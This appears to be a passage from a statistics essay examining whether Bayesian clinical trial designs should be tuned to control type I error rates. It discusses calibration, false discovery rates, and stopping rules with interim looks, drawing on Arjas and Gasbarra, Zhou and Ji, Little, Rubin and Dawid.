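Arjas and Gasbarra begin their objection with a designer whose prior and threshold give a type I error rate above the regulator's limit. The designer can then change either the prior or the threshold.

1. Suppose the designer changes the prior. It now depends on how often the organisers plan to look at the data, although the looks have no bearing on how well the drug works. Arjas and Gasbarra consider this a conflict with the core ideas of Bayesian inference.
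2. Suppose the designer raises the threshold instead. Arjas and Gasbarra mind this less, but it brings back the price of extra looks "as if through the back door", and the designer can no longer use one threshold for any number of looks.
3. In both cases the result is a hybrid of two systems that they regard as mutually inconsistent, with the Bayesian analysis subordinate to the frequentist limit.

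The betting argument for coherence shows what is wrong with a tuned prior. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the drug's effect is above 0.1. With one planned analysis, a threshold of 0.95 and a 5% error limit, the designer can use the prior N(0, 1), under which the ticket is worth 46 cents. With five planned analyses, she switches to N(0, 0.054²), under which it is worth 3 cents. A bookmaker could sell her the ticket for 46 cents, wait for the organisers to add four analyses, and buy it back for 3 cents. She would lose 43 cents whether or not the drug works, despite having learned nothing about the drug between the two trades.

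The designer can reply that she would never bet on this prior, because it is only a device for setting stopping boundaries. That removes the inconsistency, but if the prior does not express her beliefs, neither does the posterior, and she has no grounds for telling doctors that the drug works with probability 0.957. A trial that reported only "success" or "failure" could use such a prior without misleading anyone, but its conclusion would not be Bayesian.

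Users of the Jeffreys prior also let the sampling plan affect the prior, and they have mostly accepted that this violates the likelihood principle. According to *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018), Bruce Hill and James Berger both acknowledge the violation. George Box and George Tiao were untroubled that different sampling plans lead to different inferences, which they found "much less surprising than the claim that they ought to agree". A textbook that Mayo quotes says objective Bayesians have to live with some violations of the principle.

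The comparison with the Jeffreys rule does not help the tuned prior much, because the effects differ in size. Changing the plan for the coin moved the posterior mean by 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas going from one look to five adds 342 imaginary patients to the tuned prior. The Jeffreys rule is also meant to let the data dominate the inference about θ, while the tuned prior is meant only to control the error rate.

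Arjas and Gasbarra's objection therefore holds against tuned priors whenever anyone reports the posterior as a probability about the drug. This agrees with Zhou and Ji's advice to tune the threshold instead of the prior. The objection does not apply to a sceptic who sincerely holds the prior N(0, 0.054²), since she would keep it even if the number of looks changed.

### Fixed error rates and fixed losses

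An older objection to frequentist limits does not depend on the prior. Cornfield and Lindley argued in the 1960s and 1970s that a person who uses the same type I error rate for trials of every size cannot be minimising any fixed expected loss.

Suppose a drug has either no effect or an effect of 0.2. A company flips a coin to decide whether each trial has 50 patients or 1,000. Under one policy, each trial has an error rate of 5%. Under the other, the company declares success whenever the data favour an effect of 0.2 over no effect by at least 2.3 to 1.

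| Policy | Error rate, 50 patients | Error rate, 1,000 patients | Overall error rate | Overall power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% at each size | 5% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| Same likelihood ratio at each size | 10% | 0.05% | 5% | 78% |

The two policies approve useless drugs equally often, but the one with a constant likelihood ratio finds more of the effective ones, so it has the lower expected loss whatever the losses from false approvals and missed drugs. The large trial has almost 100% power under either policy, so it gains almost nothing from the 5% limit. Under that limit, the company can declare success in the large trial with an observed average of 0.052, although such data favour no effect over an effect of 0.2 by about 14,700 to 1.

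Gandenberger (2017), in *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions*, proves the general result for two hypotheses. The rule with the lowest expected loss approves the drug when the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against the drug times the relative loss from a false approval. This cutoff is the same for every stopping rule and sample size.

The objection is weaker if the drug's effect can take any value. An effect of 0.05 might also be worth finding, and the policy with a 5% error rate at each trial size finds it 29% of the time, against 11% for the policy with a constant likelihood ratio. So neither policy is better for every effect. A Bayesian with a flat prior and a threshold of 0.95 has a 5% error rate in any trial with a single analysis, whatever its size. Cornfield and Lindley's point therefore holds for a choice between two specific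 effects, or for a prior with a lump of probability on zero, but not for the simplest version of the running example.

It applies to the running example once there are interim analyses. The table translates the thresholds that keep the error rate at 5% with the wide prior into the losses they imply:

| Planned looks | Threshold | False success counts as this many missed drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 19 |
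| 2 | 0.970 | 32 |
| 5 | 0.983 | 58 |
| 10 | 0.988 | 82 |

A designer who tunes the threshold therefore acts as if approving a useless drug became worse each time the organisers added an interim look at the data, although the extra looks make it no worse for a patient who takes the drug.

### Evidence and decisions

Zhou and Ji defend the tuned threshold by arguing that the likelihood principle concerns evidence, and that a decision can reasonably depend on other things too. They first describe an example from Berry in which the principle seems to rule out the frequentist answer. Investigators A and B report data on the same 200 patients, whose average outcome gives a z-statistic of 1.75. A had planned to enrol 200 more if z was 1.88 or lower, while B had planned to stop at 200. A cannot declare success, but B can, because a single analysis at the 5% level requires a z of only 1.645. Under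 the likelihood principle, however, they have the same evidence.

Zhou and Ji then describe two Bayesian investigators, C and D. Both have the prior N(0, 1), the same 200 patients with a z of 1.75, and a maximum of 400 patients. C has planned another look at 300 patients, while D has planned none before 400. Each assigns a loss of 1 to every further patient, 400 to missing a drug that works, and 7,600 to a false success.

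C and D both assign probability 0.0404 to the drug not working, so stopping now and declaring success has an expected loss of 0.0404 × 7,600, or about 307. If D continues, she must pay 200 for 200 more patients, and the expected loss from a wrong decision at the end is about 123. The total is about 323, so D stops. C may be able to stop after only 100 more patients, which reduces the expected loss from continuing to about 267, so C continues.

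C and D are both rational and agree completely about the evidence, yet they make different decisions because their plans differ. A Bayesian's decision may therefore depend on looks that have not happened yet. As in frequentist practice, the investigator with more planned looks requires more evidence to stop early.

However, Zhou and Ji's example gives no reason to count the looks that have already happened. At the last analysis no further look remains, so C and D would use the same threshold, 0.95, however many times they had checked before. A designer who tunes the threshold for five looks requires 0.983 at the last analysis. The trial with an average of 0.058 after 1,000 patients, which fails the tuned threshold only because of the four earlier looks, would succeed for both C and D. The example therefore justifies part of the increase in the threshold at early looks but none of it at the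 last one.

### A regulator with a long-run record

Gandenberger gives a reason for a Bayesian to penalize a trial for earlier looks at its data. He compares two scientists testing the same drug. Mammona wants approval above all else, so she keeps enrolling patients until the results look good or the money runs out. Charis cares only about whether the drug works, and fixes the number of patients in advance. If they get the same data, Krino, a Bayesian regulator, reaches the same posterior for both. But Krino will deal with many such scientists, and they will notice which designs he rewards.

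In Gandenberger's illustration, patients recover with probability 3/7 if the drug is useless and 6/7 if it works. Each recovery doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of the drug, and each failure divides it by four. If Krino gives the drug an even chance of working and considers approving a useless drug four times as bad as missing a good one, he should approve it when the likelihood ratio is at least 4.

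Charis tests 10 patients, and with this cutoff Krino approves 2% of useless drugs and 84% of good ones. Mammona stops as soon as the ratio reaches 4, which can happen after two patients. If she has plenty of money, Krino approves nearly all the good drugs and 25% of the useless ones. Over 100 useless and 100 good drugs, his loss, measured in missed drugs, is about 24 with Charis's design and 100 with Mammona's. He would also lose 100 by approving nothing, because Mammona stops exactly at the cutoff, where an approval is only just worth granting.

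Krino therefore gains by announcing that he will require a higher ratio from trials like Mammona's, or refuse them altogether. He has to commit in advance because, once Mammona's data arrive, they are as good as the same data from Charis, and he would be tempted to accept them. Gandenberger says the argument does not apply to the only survivor of a catastrophe who finds the drug and a report of Mammona's trial. Nobody is left to respond to incentives, so the survivor should ignore the stopping rule, though Gandenberger admits that this may seem counterintuitive.

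This is a better defence of tuned thresholds than the one from C and D, because it also applies to the last look. In effect, it gives a regulator a reason to count a false success as worse when there have been more looks. But it does not explain why the penalty should be whatever keeps the type I error rate at 5% or 2.5%. It is also weaker when applied to a trial with five scheduled looks than to Mammona, who checks after every patient and stops at the first success. Krino could deal with her by requiring a minimum number of patients, without using an error rate.

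Arjas and Gasbarra are right that tuning the threshold brings back the penalty for interim looks. A regulator may have good reasons to impose this practical burden, and it does not make the analysis incoherent. The charge of inconsistency holds only if the designer tunes the threshold without considering anyone's incentives and has no reason to think that false successes become worse as looks accumulate.

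### Wald's theorem

A mathematical result also counts against the claim that tuning combines two incompatible systems. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved that, under general conditions, every admissible procedure is the best one for some prior and loss function, or a limit of such procedures. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure does at least as well for every value of θ and better for some. The one-sided 5% test, for example, is the limit of using a threshold of 0.95 with a normal prior as the prior's width grows without bound.

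There is a near match among the five-look designs described earlier. The one that Zhou and Ji tuned through the loss from a false success has almost the same boundaries for z as the frequentist rule that spends one percentage point of error at each look:

| Patients so far | Bayesian design, minimum expected loss | Frequentist design, 1% of error per look |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 400 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
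| 600 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| 800 | 2.09 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.91 | 1.96 |

So a coherent Bayesian could choose a boundary that controls error rates. Arjas and Gasbarra are wrong if they mean that no single design can satisfy both sides. But Wald's theorem guarantees only that some prior and loss function would justify the design, and nobody may hold them. In the 1,000-patient trial above, where the effect is either 0 or 0.2, the 5% test is best for someone who starts with even odds and considers missing an effective drug about 14,700 times as bad as approving an ineffective one. The prior and losses that justify a frequentist rule can also change with the sample size and the number of looks. The theorem therefore reconciles individual designs with Bayesian theory, but not a policy of using the same error rate for all of them.

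### Checking a finished design

Many Bayesians tune neither the prior nor the threshold but still calculate the type I error rate of their chosen design. This does not conflict with the likelihood principle, which concerns the evidence in observed data, because there are no data before a trial starts. Anyone who compares designs at that stage has to average over possible results, as C and D did when they calculated the expected loss from continuing.

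An example from Berger and Wolpert shows why a method's long-run success rate is useful before the data arrive but not afterwards. Two independent readings each fall 1 above or 1 below an unknown θ, with equal chances. If they differ, the estimate is their midpoint. If they agree, it is the shared reading minus 1. Over many repetitions the estimate is right 75% of the time, which is a sensible figure for choosing the method. But reporting 75% after seeing the readings ignores what they show, because the estimate is certainly right if they differ and has a 50% chance of being right if they agree.

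Zhou and Ji make the same distinction. They would use error rates when designing a trial, but prefer Bayesian measures for reporting the evidence once it is over. Arjas and Gasbarra object to a pre-trial average calculated for a drug with exactly no effect, but not to pre-trial averages in general. They offer regulators one of their own, which the next section explains.

Yet this average can reveal a mistake in the prior. With the prior N(0, 1) and a look after every patient, a drug with no effect succeeds 39% of the time. A designer alarmed by this rate may add the lump of probability at zero described earlier. If the organisers later cut the looks to five, she would keep the lump, because her opinion of the drug has not changed. A designer who had instead narrowed the prior until the rate fell to 5% would have to widen it again to keep the rate at 5%.

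## What does it mean for a Bayesian design to be calibrated?

Rubin and Little used "calibration" to mean something close to calculating an error rate to find a mistake in the prior, without tuning the prior to a target. Zhou and Ji use the word more narrowly, for a way of setting a trial's prior and thresholds. Arjas and Gasbarra doubt that this version differs from ordinary Bayesian inference.

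### Rubin and Little

In the early 1980s, applied statisticians commonly thought that a Bayesian's only task was to elicit a model before the data arrived, and that Bayes' rule would then supply the best design and every conclusion. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argued that Bayesians should calculate frequencies too. In a passage that Little quotes, he says that an applied statistician's principles should be Bayesian, but that the results should be "calibrated to the real world". Comparing probabilities with frequencies can show that a Bayesian is wrong. If someone gives 95% probability to each of 100 statements about different drugs and only 70 are true, something was wrong with the models.

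Little (2006), in *Calibrated Bayes*, proposes using Bayesian methods for inference within a model, and frequency calculations to build and check the model. Bayes' rule gives one clear answer once the model and prior are chosen, but it is much less help in choosing the model, and a bad model leads to bad answers. Frequentist theory has good tools for criticising a model, but Little finds it weak at inference because it has no general recipe for producing estimates and often leaves unclear which hypothetical repetitions of the study are relevant.

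One of Little's examples has seven measurements with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The usual 95% interval for the true mean is 1 ± 0.92. If the experimenter knows that the true standard deviation is 1.5, the interval is 1 ± 1.11. If the experimenter knows only that it is at least 1.5, because the instrument alone varies that much, a Bayesian can build this limit into a reference prior and get 1 ± 1.45, which is sensibly wider. Little knows of no frequentist interval that has exactly 95% coverage and also takes proper account of the limit.

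Little then checks the fitted model by asking how often seven new measurements predicted from it would vary as little as the real ones did. This would happen about 6.5% of the time, which he calls low but not exceptional, so he keeps the model.

George Box proposed a different check in 1980, which compares the data with what the model and prior predicted beforehand. Under the sceptical prior N(0, 0.1²), the average of 200 patients should be within about 0.24 of zero 95% of the time. An average of 0.6 or more has about a one in two million chance, so anyone who observed one would have to doubt the prior.

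Little dislikes how much this check depends on the prior, even when the prior hardly affects the conclusion. Suppose the average were 6. The prior N(0, 1) would fail the check badly and N(0, 10²) would pass it easily, yet the posterior means would be 5.97 and 6.00. A flat prior makes no prediction, so Box's check can't be applied to it.

Rubin's check, which Little used for the seven measurements, makes its predictions from the posterior. With the sceptical prior and an average of 0.6, the posterior mean is 0.4, and another 200 patients would average 0.6 or more about 1.4% of the time. This is a much weaker warning than one in two million, because the posterior has already moved towards the data. Critics object that the method uses the data twice, which Little acknowledges, but he still considers it promising.

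Little (2011), in *Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular*, says he wants models whose 95% credible intervals would contain the unknown value in 95% of repeated samples. Surveys often sample some groups more heavily than others, and a model that ignores the groups can be seriously biased even when it passes standard diagnostics. He therefore prefers models that include the groups from the start.

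In the later *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, Rubin argues that Bayesian methods are better at generating sensible procedures for complicated problems. He still wants frequentist evaluations of those procedures, because every model, including a Bayesian one, is an oversimplification.

### The narrower sense

Little's version applies to any statistical model, and his examples include survey weights and the people a census misses. Zhou and Ji apply the idea to one decision, which is when a trial should stop and declare success. Their designer would work roughly as follows:

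1. List plausible population distributions for the true effects of drugs in a series of trials.
2. For each one, draw thousands of true effects and simulate a trial for each effect.
3. Count how often the design declares success, and how often the drug in question does not work.
4. Change the prior or the thresholds until the error rates are acceptable for every distribution on the list.

The frequencies here come from different drugs, whereas Little's repeated samples all have the same true value, so a design can pass one test and fail the other. With 200 patients, the 95% credible interval from the sceptical prior contains the true effect in about 98% of repetitions if that effect is 0 and about 84% if it is 0.2. If the true effects in a series of trials follow N(0, 0.1²), coverage averages exactly 95% across the series. Zhou and Ji would then call the intervals calibrated, while someone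 who applied Little's 2011 criterion to an effect of 0.2 would not.

Zhou and Ji describe their approach as a middle ground between type I error control and subjective design. Controlling the type I error rate means limiting the share of useless drugs that pass in every conceivable series of trials, including one in which every drug has an effect of exactly zero. A calibrated designer only has to consider series that could plausibly occur, while a subjective designer doesn't have to consider any.

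### Two rates

Zhou and Ji's two rates have the same numerator, the number of false successes. The denominator is the number of all declared successes for the false discovery rate, and the number of all trials of drugs that do not work for the false positive rate.

The difference can be large. Arjas and Gasbarra consider trials with a 5% type I error rate and 80% power, and ask what share of the successes are false positives if one in five or one in ten of the drugs works. The table gives the counts for 1,000 such trials, with an extra row for a field in which half the drugs work.

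| Drugs that work | True successes | False successes | False positive rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 400 | 25 | 5% | 6% |
| 1 in 5 | 160 | 40 | 5% | 20% |
| 1 in 10 | 80 | 45 | 5% | 36% |

The method is equally strict in every row. The false discovery rate rises because fewer of the drugs work, while the useless ones still pass at the same rate. Similarly, most positive results from a test for a rare disease can be false even if the test is rarely wrong.

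Different error rates matter to different people. A patient taking an approved drug cares about the false discovery rate, the share of approved drugs that don't work. So does a company deciding whether to pay for the next stage of development, which is the reason Zhou and Ji give for controlling false successes. The false positive rate is more relevant to a regulator who wants to discourage companies from testing useless drugs in the hope that one will pass by chance.

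Other statisticians use "false discovery rate" for a slightly different quantity, which counts as zero when there are no discoveries. Zhou and Ji's version corresponds to what John Storey called the positive false discovery rate in 2003.

### Why the number of looks does not matter

If the prior matches the population distribution and the model for patients' outcomes is right, the false discovery rate cannot exceed 1 minus the threshold, however often anyone looks at the data. For a threshold of 0.95, the limit is 5%.

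The proof sorts successful trials by the data they had when they stopped. Consider all the trials that stopped with one particular set of results. When the prior is the real distribution of effects, the posterior is the real distribution of effects among the trials that produce those results. So the share of useless drugs in this group equals the posterior probability that the drug does not work. The trials in the group declared success, so that probability was below 5%. Every successful trial belongs to some such group. Since each group contains fewer than 5% useless drugs, so do the successes as a whole. In symbols, with γ for the threshold,

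false discovery rate = average of Pr(θ ≤ 0 | data at stopping) over successful trials < 1 − γ

The stopping rule does not affect the argument because it depends only on the data, which are the same for every trial in a group. If the threshold varies from look to look, the limit is 1 minus the lowest threshold.

In Gandenberger's example, the regulator Krino approves a drug only when the posterior probability that it is good is at least 0.8. He approves practically all of Mammona's good drugs and 25% of her useless ones. With equal numbers of each, 25 of every 125 approvals are false, or 20%, the highest rate his cutoff allows. Charis tests a fixed 10 patients per drug, and only about 2% of her approved drugs are useless.

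Zhou and Ji prove the limit slightly differently in an appendix, but their proof has a gap. They assume that if a successful trial had continued to its maximum size, its posterior probability of benefit would still be above the threshold, which isn't always true. Suppose a trial with the wide prior averages 0.12 after 200 patients. The probability of benefit is 0.955, so the trial stops. If another 800 patients had enrolled and averaged 0.02, the probability would have fallen to 0.897.

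The limit still holds, because the probability at stopping is the average of the probabilities the trial might have ended with if it had continued. Trials that would have risen further balance those that would have fallen below the threshold. Arjas and Gasbarra avoid the problem by averaging the posterior at stopping, as in the proof above.

A limit on the false positive rate follows. If at most 5% of successes are false, there is at most one false success for every 19 true ones. There can't be more true successes than working drugs. So

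false positive rate ≤ (1 − γ)/γ × (share of drugs that work)/(share that do not)

With a threshold of 0.95 and a prior centred on zero, the limit on the share of useless drugs the design can pass is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. If only one drug in five works, the limit is 1.3%. If four in five work, it is 21%, so the design could pass a fifth of the useless drugs and still keep the false discovery rate at 5%, because few of the drugs tested would be useless.

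### How 39% and 5.3% can both be right

With the wide prior N(0, 1), a threshold of 0.95 and an analysis after every patient, a trial design passes 39% of drugs that have no effect. But across a series of trials in which the drugs' true effects follow this prior, the false positive rate is at most 5.3%.

As with Berry's martingale argument, the lower figure is an average over all useless drugs, only 8% of which have effects between −0.1 and 0. Even if each of these had a 39% chance of success, they would add only about 3 percentage points to the false positive rate. About 62% of the useless drugs make patients worse by more than half a standard deviation, and such a drug has less than a 10% chance of ever crossing the threshold. For a drug that makes patients worse by one standard deviation, the chance is below 1%.

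The 5.3% is reassuring only if the effects of useless drugs vary as much as N(0, 1) implies. If every drug in a series of trials had an effect of exactly zero, the false positive rate would be 39% and the false discovery rate would be 100%, because every success would be false. This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that drug effects follow the prior.

### What happens when the prior is wrong

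Zhou and Ji simulated trials in which the analysis prior either matched or differed from the distribution of true effects. They drew true effects from N(0, 0.1²), N(0, 0.5²) or N(0, 1), and analysed the trials with priors of standard deviation 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 10. Each trial had up to 1,000 patients and a threshold of 0.95, with 1, 2, 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 equally spaced looks. They simulated 10,000 trials for each of the 72 scenarios.

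In the 18 scenarios where the prior matches the population distribution, the false discovery rate never exceeded 5.2%, and the excess over 5% is small enough to be simulation noise. The false positive rate never exceeded 5.3%, and between 94.7% and 95.3% of the 95% credible intervals contained the true effect.

Priors that were too wide did worse, especially with many looks. These are the false discovery rates when the true effects came from N(0, 0.1²):

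| Looks | Prior N(0, 0.1²), matching | Prior N(0, 1) | Prior N(0, 10²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 4.2% | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.2% | 19.9% | 22.5% |

The rate rises even in the matching column, though it stays near or below the limit. With a single analysis after 1,000 patients, most successful trials pass the threshold by a wide margin, which means few of the successes are false. With an analysis after every patient, a trial stops as soon as it crosses the threshold, when the probability of benefit is barely above 0.95.

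The wide priors fail because they let trials stop on very little data. Suppose a trial stops after 10 patients with an average of 0.55. Under the prior N(0, 10²), the probability of benefit is 0.959. If the true effects of such drugs follow N(0, 0.1²), the correct probability is 0.70, so the analyst expects about 4% of such successes to be false, but the real share is 30%. In the most extreme scenario, which used the prior N(0, 10²) and 1,000 looks, the false positive rate was 23.5%.

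Rosenbaum and Rubin (1984), in *Sensitivity of Bayes Inference with Data-Dependent Stopping Rules*, accept that in a formal sense a stopping rule may leave Bayesian inference unaffected, but they argue that a wrong prior does more damage in repeated use when stopping depends on the data. They show this with 95% intervals from an incorrect flat prior. Little concludes that in practice a Bayesian should apply no penalty for interim looks, but should justify and check the model more carefully when there are any.

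The danger seems small for an ordinary trial. Even the unrealistically wide prior N(0, 10²) gave a false discovery rate of only about 5% with ten looks, and most trials have fewer. The danger matters much more for designs that update their results after every patient.

#### Priors that are too narrow

A prior that is too narrow keeps the two error rates low but distorts the estimates. When the true effects came from N(0, 1) and the analyst used the sceptical prior N(0, 0.1²), the false discovery rate was at most 0.3%, but the 95% credible intervals contained the true effect in only 46.8% of trials with one look and 33.8% with 1,000 looks.

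A drug with a true effect of 1 shows why. If the data are analysed after every patient, such a trial typically stops after about 18, when the sceptical prior still carries the weight of 100 imaginary patients. The estimated effect is then about 0.15, with a credible interval from −0.03 to 0.33. The conclusion that the drug works is correct, but the estimate of its effect is far too low.

Zhou and Ji use the simulations to show how a designer could choose a prior. To keep both rates at about 5% in every scenario, the prior's standard deviation should be no more than 0.1. With no more than ten looks, it can be as high as 1. This advice is based on the two rates, but the narrow prior has very poor coverage if the true effects are large. A designer who plans ten looks would do better with a standard deviation of 1, which kept the false discovery rate below 5% and coverage at 93.9% or more in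 all these scenarios. A designer who wants to check after every patient could keep a wide prior and raise the threshold, as Zhou and Ji recommend for frequentist tuning.

The simulations also leave out two kinds of mistake. Every prior and every population distribution has a mean of zero, so no analyst is too optimistic about drugs in general. And patients' outcomes always follow the normal curve that the analyst assumes, so the simulations test the prior but not the rest of the model. Little's concern was the whole model. Rubin came to think that intervals with accurate Bayesian coverage whatever the truth are "essentially impossible in practice" (*Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*).

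### False Discovery Probability

Arjas and Gasbarra want regulators to replace the type I error rate with what they call the False Discovery Probability. This is the probability, under the regulator's prior, that the drug does not work, given that the trial ends in a declared success. It describes one trial, from the point of view of someone who holds that prior and has not yet seen any data, so defining it does not require imagining a series of trials.

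They argue that this answers the regulator's question, which is how likely a trial's success is to be false. The type I error rate instead gives the chance of a success if the drug does nothing.

By the averaging argument above, the False Discovery Probability is always below 1 minus the threshold. A regulator who accepts a prior and a threshold of 0.95 therefore knows before the trial, without any simulation, that this probability is below 5%. Once a trial has succeeded, the regulator can replace the 5% limit with the posterior probability, given the trial's data, that the discovery is false. Arjas and Gasbarra define a matching quantity, the False Futility Probability, for the sponsor's decision to give up on a drug.

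They count the automatic guarantee as an advantage, but it is also a weakness, because even a badly chosen prior satisfies it. Take the enthusiastic prior N(0.2, 0.1²) with 100 patients, one analysis and a threshold of 0.95. Under this prior, only about 0.7% of successes would be false. But if the true effects of the drugs that companies test follow N(0, 0.1²), 20% of successes are false. Zhou and Ji's simulations could reveal the problem if the designer included a series centred on zero, but the False Discovery Probability could not, because it uses the same prior to judge the design as to analyse the data.

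Arjas and Gasbarra rely on regulators to reject such a prior. That safeguard is reasonable, but it means a False Discovery Probability below 5% gives a regulator no information beyond what they had when they approved the prior and the threshold.

### Why not use the population distribution as the prior?

Arjas and Gasbarra's main objection to the calibrated approach is that its own assumptions seem to make it unnecessary, by reducing it to ordinary Bayesian inference with different names for the results. Zhou and Ji treat each trial as a random draw from a population of trials with some distribution of true effects. If the designer knows that distribution, it is the obvious prior for the next trial. The false discovery rate then equals the False Discovery Probability, and the false positive rate equals the corresponding probability of success for a drug that does not work.

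They do see some use in having both names. Storey proved that, for a series of independent tests of the same kind, his version of the false discovery rate is also a conditional probability. A sponsor can therefore present a number as a probability about one trial, and a frequentist regulator can read the same number as a long-run rate.

The mathematics is right, but it covers only the 18 scenarios in which the prior matched. Zhou and Ji's approach is most useful in the other 54, where the designer isn't sure of the distribution and wants to know how badly a design performs if the prior is wrong.

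A Bayesian can answer this too by assigning probabilities to the possible distributions and averaging them into one prior, but this gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the designer thinks it equally likely that one drug in ten works or that one in two does. The averaged prior gives a drug a 30% chance of working, so the data must favour the drug by about 44 to 1 to reach a probability of 0.95. Suppose also that trials have plenty of patients and stop exactly when the evidence reaches that ratio, so nearly all the working drugs succeed.

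| Drugs that work | False discoveries, averaged prior | False discoveries, pessimistic prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 17% | 5% |
| 1 in 2 | 2% | under 1% |
| Average over both possibilities | 5% | about 1% |

With the averaged prior, 5% of successes are false overall, but 17% are false if the pessimistic possibility is true. A calibrated designer who wants no more than 5% in either case has to use the pessimistic prior. The data must then favour the drug by 171 to 1, which requires more patients.

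Given the same information, a Bayesian designer accepts a design if errors are rare on average over their own uncertainty, while a calibrated designer wants errors to be rare in every scenario that seems plausible. The calibrated rule is harder to justify by coherence because it gives all these scenarios the same weight, however unlikely. A regulator who will have to defend their record later may still reasonably prefer it.

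Arjas and Gasbarra do see a role for frequency calculations outside the analysis of the trial itself. Earlier trials can help experts choose a prior. After approval, companies keep collecting data on a drug, and comparing these data with the trial's predictions would show whether the predictions were good. This comparison is closer to Rubin's original idea than to Zhou and Ji's version of it. With yes/no outcomes, as in Arjas and Gasbarra's own trials, the likelihood has a standard form, so they think checking the model can realistically only mean checking the prior.

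### Do the comparisons still need doing?

Arjas and Gasbarra also cite Frank Harrell's demonstration that posterior probabilities stay accurate under continuous monitoring. Harrell simulated 50,000 trials of up to 500 patients each, analysing the data after every patient. He drew the true effects from a sceptical prior, a mixture of two normal distributions centred on zero, and used the same prior in the analysis. A trial stopped for success when the posterior probability of benefit reached 0.95, and for futility when the posterior probability that the effect was below 0.05 reached 0.9.

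| Outcome | Trials | Average probability at stopping | Share in which the conclusion was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20,393 | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| Futility | 28,438 | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| Reached 500 patients | 1,169 | | |

In trials that stopped early for success, the posterior mean was also correct on average, while the observed average overstated the drug's effect, as it usually does. This should reassure anyone who suspects that looking at the data often must corrupt a posterior. But Harrell generated the effects from the same prior he used in the analysis, which guaranteed this result, so it can't help a reader who doubts the prior.

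An expert who read an early version of Arjas and Gasbarra's paper complained that it made strong claims for Bayesian methods without showing what they added. The expert asked for calculations at various true response rates, including the number of patients needed, the chance of stopping early, the type I error rate and power, the false discovery probability and the chance of a correct decision. The expert also wanted all of these compared with frequentist designs that have interim analyses.

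Arjas and Gasbarra quote the request and reject it. They read it as requiring a large research programme before anyone could publish a dissenting opinion. They add that even extensive simulations can't settle a disagreement about foundations, because the two sides disagree about what a probability is and whether results that did not occur should count.

This seems right about the foundations, since no simulation could prove that the type I error rate is the wrong thing to control. But most of the expert's list is practical. Whatever a company believes about probability, to choose between two designs it needs to know how many patients each will require and how often each will find a drug that works. The False Discovery Probability doesn't measure either, and a design that almost never declares success can meet the 5% limit as easily as a good one.

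Arjas and Gasbarra simulated two-arm trials with yes/no outcomes, up to 500 patients and a minimum worthwhile difference of 5 percentage points in the response rate. When the new treatment was better by more than that, the trials declared success in about 87% of cases by 200 patients and 90% by 500. When it was better by less, about three quarters ended as inconclusive within 250 patients. These figures are averages over many true response rates, so they are operating characteristics in Zhou and Ji's sense. They chose uniform priors for simplicity and say that nobody would be likely to use them in a real trial. The paper does not include a frequentist design for comparison.

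A sponsor in the United States would probably have to do these calculations anyway. One of the measures in the FDA's 2026 draft guidance, the share of declared successes in which the drug works, is 1 minus the false discovery rate. Because the draft asks for both optimistic and pessimistic assumptions, the limit that follows automatically from the sponsor's own prior would not be enough.

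## Can anyone know that a prior is calibrated?

The guarantees of a calibrated design depend on its prior resembling the population distribution. A designer can use simulations to estimate how much harm a wrong prior would do, but not to find out whether the prior is wrong. Introspection can't settle this either, because a coherent person must expect their own prior to be calibrated.

### A forecaster's opinion of their own record

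Suppose that each evening a forecaster announces the probability of rain for the next day. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% forecast, and likewise for other probabilities. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved that coherent forecasters who learn each day's outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run.

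The proof uses each day's error, which is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for a dry day) minus the forecast. With a forecast of 30%, the error is 0.7 if it rains and −0.3 if it doesn't. By the forecaster's own probabilities, its average is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. The forecaster has already taken account of everything that happened earlier, so past errors don't help predict the next one. The errors therefore behave like wins and losses in a fair game, and their average shrinks to zero as the number of days grows.

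A coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated over all days and over any subset, such as Mondays or days after rain, if the rule for choosing a day uses only what the forecaster knew the evening before. The forecaster is also certain that 75% credible intervals for the next day's temperature will contain the actual temperature 75% of the time.

Every average in the proof uses the forecaster's own probabilities, so the theorem describes what coherent forecasters must believe about their own calibration. Kadane, commenting on Dawid, imagined a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and therefore certain of being calibrated, but a few days of ordinary weather would prove them wrong.

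The daily feedback is essential. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that without it, people expect to be calibrated on a set of exchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent. Drug development often lacks quick feedback. The designer who thought it equally likely that 10% or 50% of drugs work gave each new drug a 30% chance. If she must assess a thousand drugs before learning any results, she is sure that close to 10% or close to 50% of them will work, so she is sure that her 30% will not match the frequency, although it is the right probability for her to give each drug. With feedback, she would move towards 10% or 50% as the results came in.

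Suppose it rained on only 20% of the days to which an experienced forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. People who use the forecasts might sensibly read "30%" as 20% from then on. Dawid argues that the forecaster cannot coherently do the same. The forecaster has already taken the past record into account in giving 30% for tomorrow, so changing it to 20% would mean having two probabilities for one event on the same information. Even if 80% of past temperatures had exceeded the forecaster's medians, the forecaster would still have to give a probability of one half that the next temperature exceeds the next median to be coherent.

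Dawid found it hard to accept the theorem's implication that a coherent forecaster must give zero probability to being miscalibrated. No realistic forecaster thinks miscalibration impossible, and Dawid endorsed a version of what Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving zero probability to anything that might really happen. He concluded that forecasters should use their own probabilities while they seem to work and repair them when they fail, as doctors do with a computer program for diagnosis. He admitted that this process is incoherent and that nothing guarantees it will do better than a coherent one.

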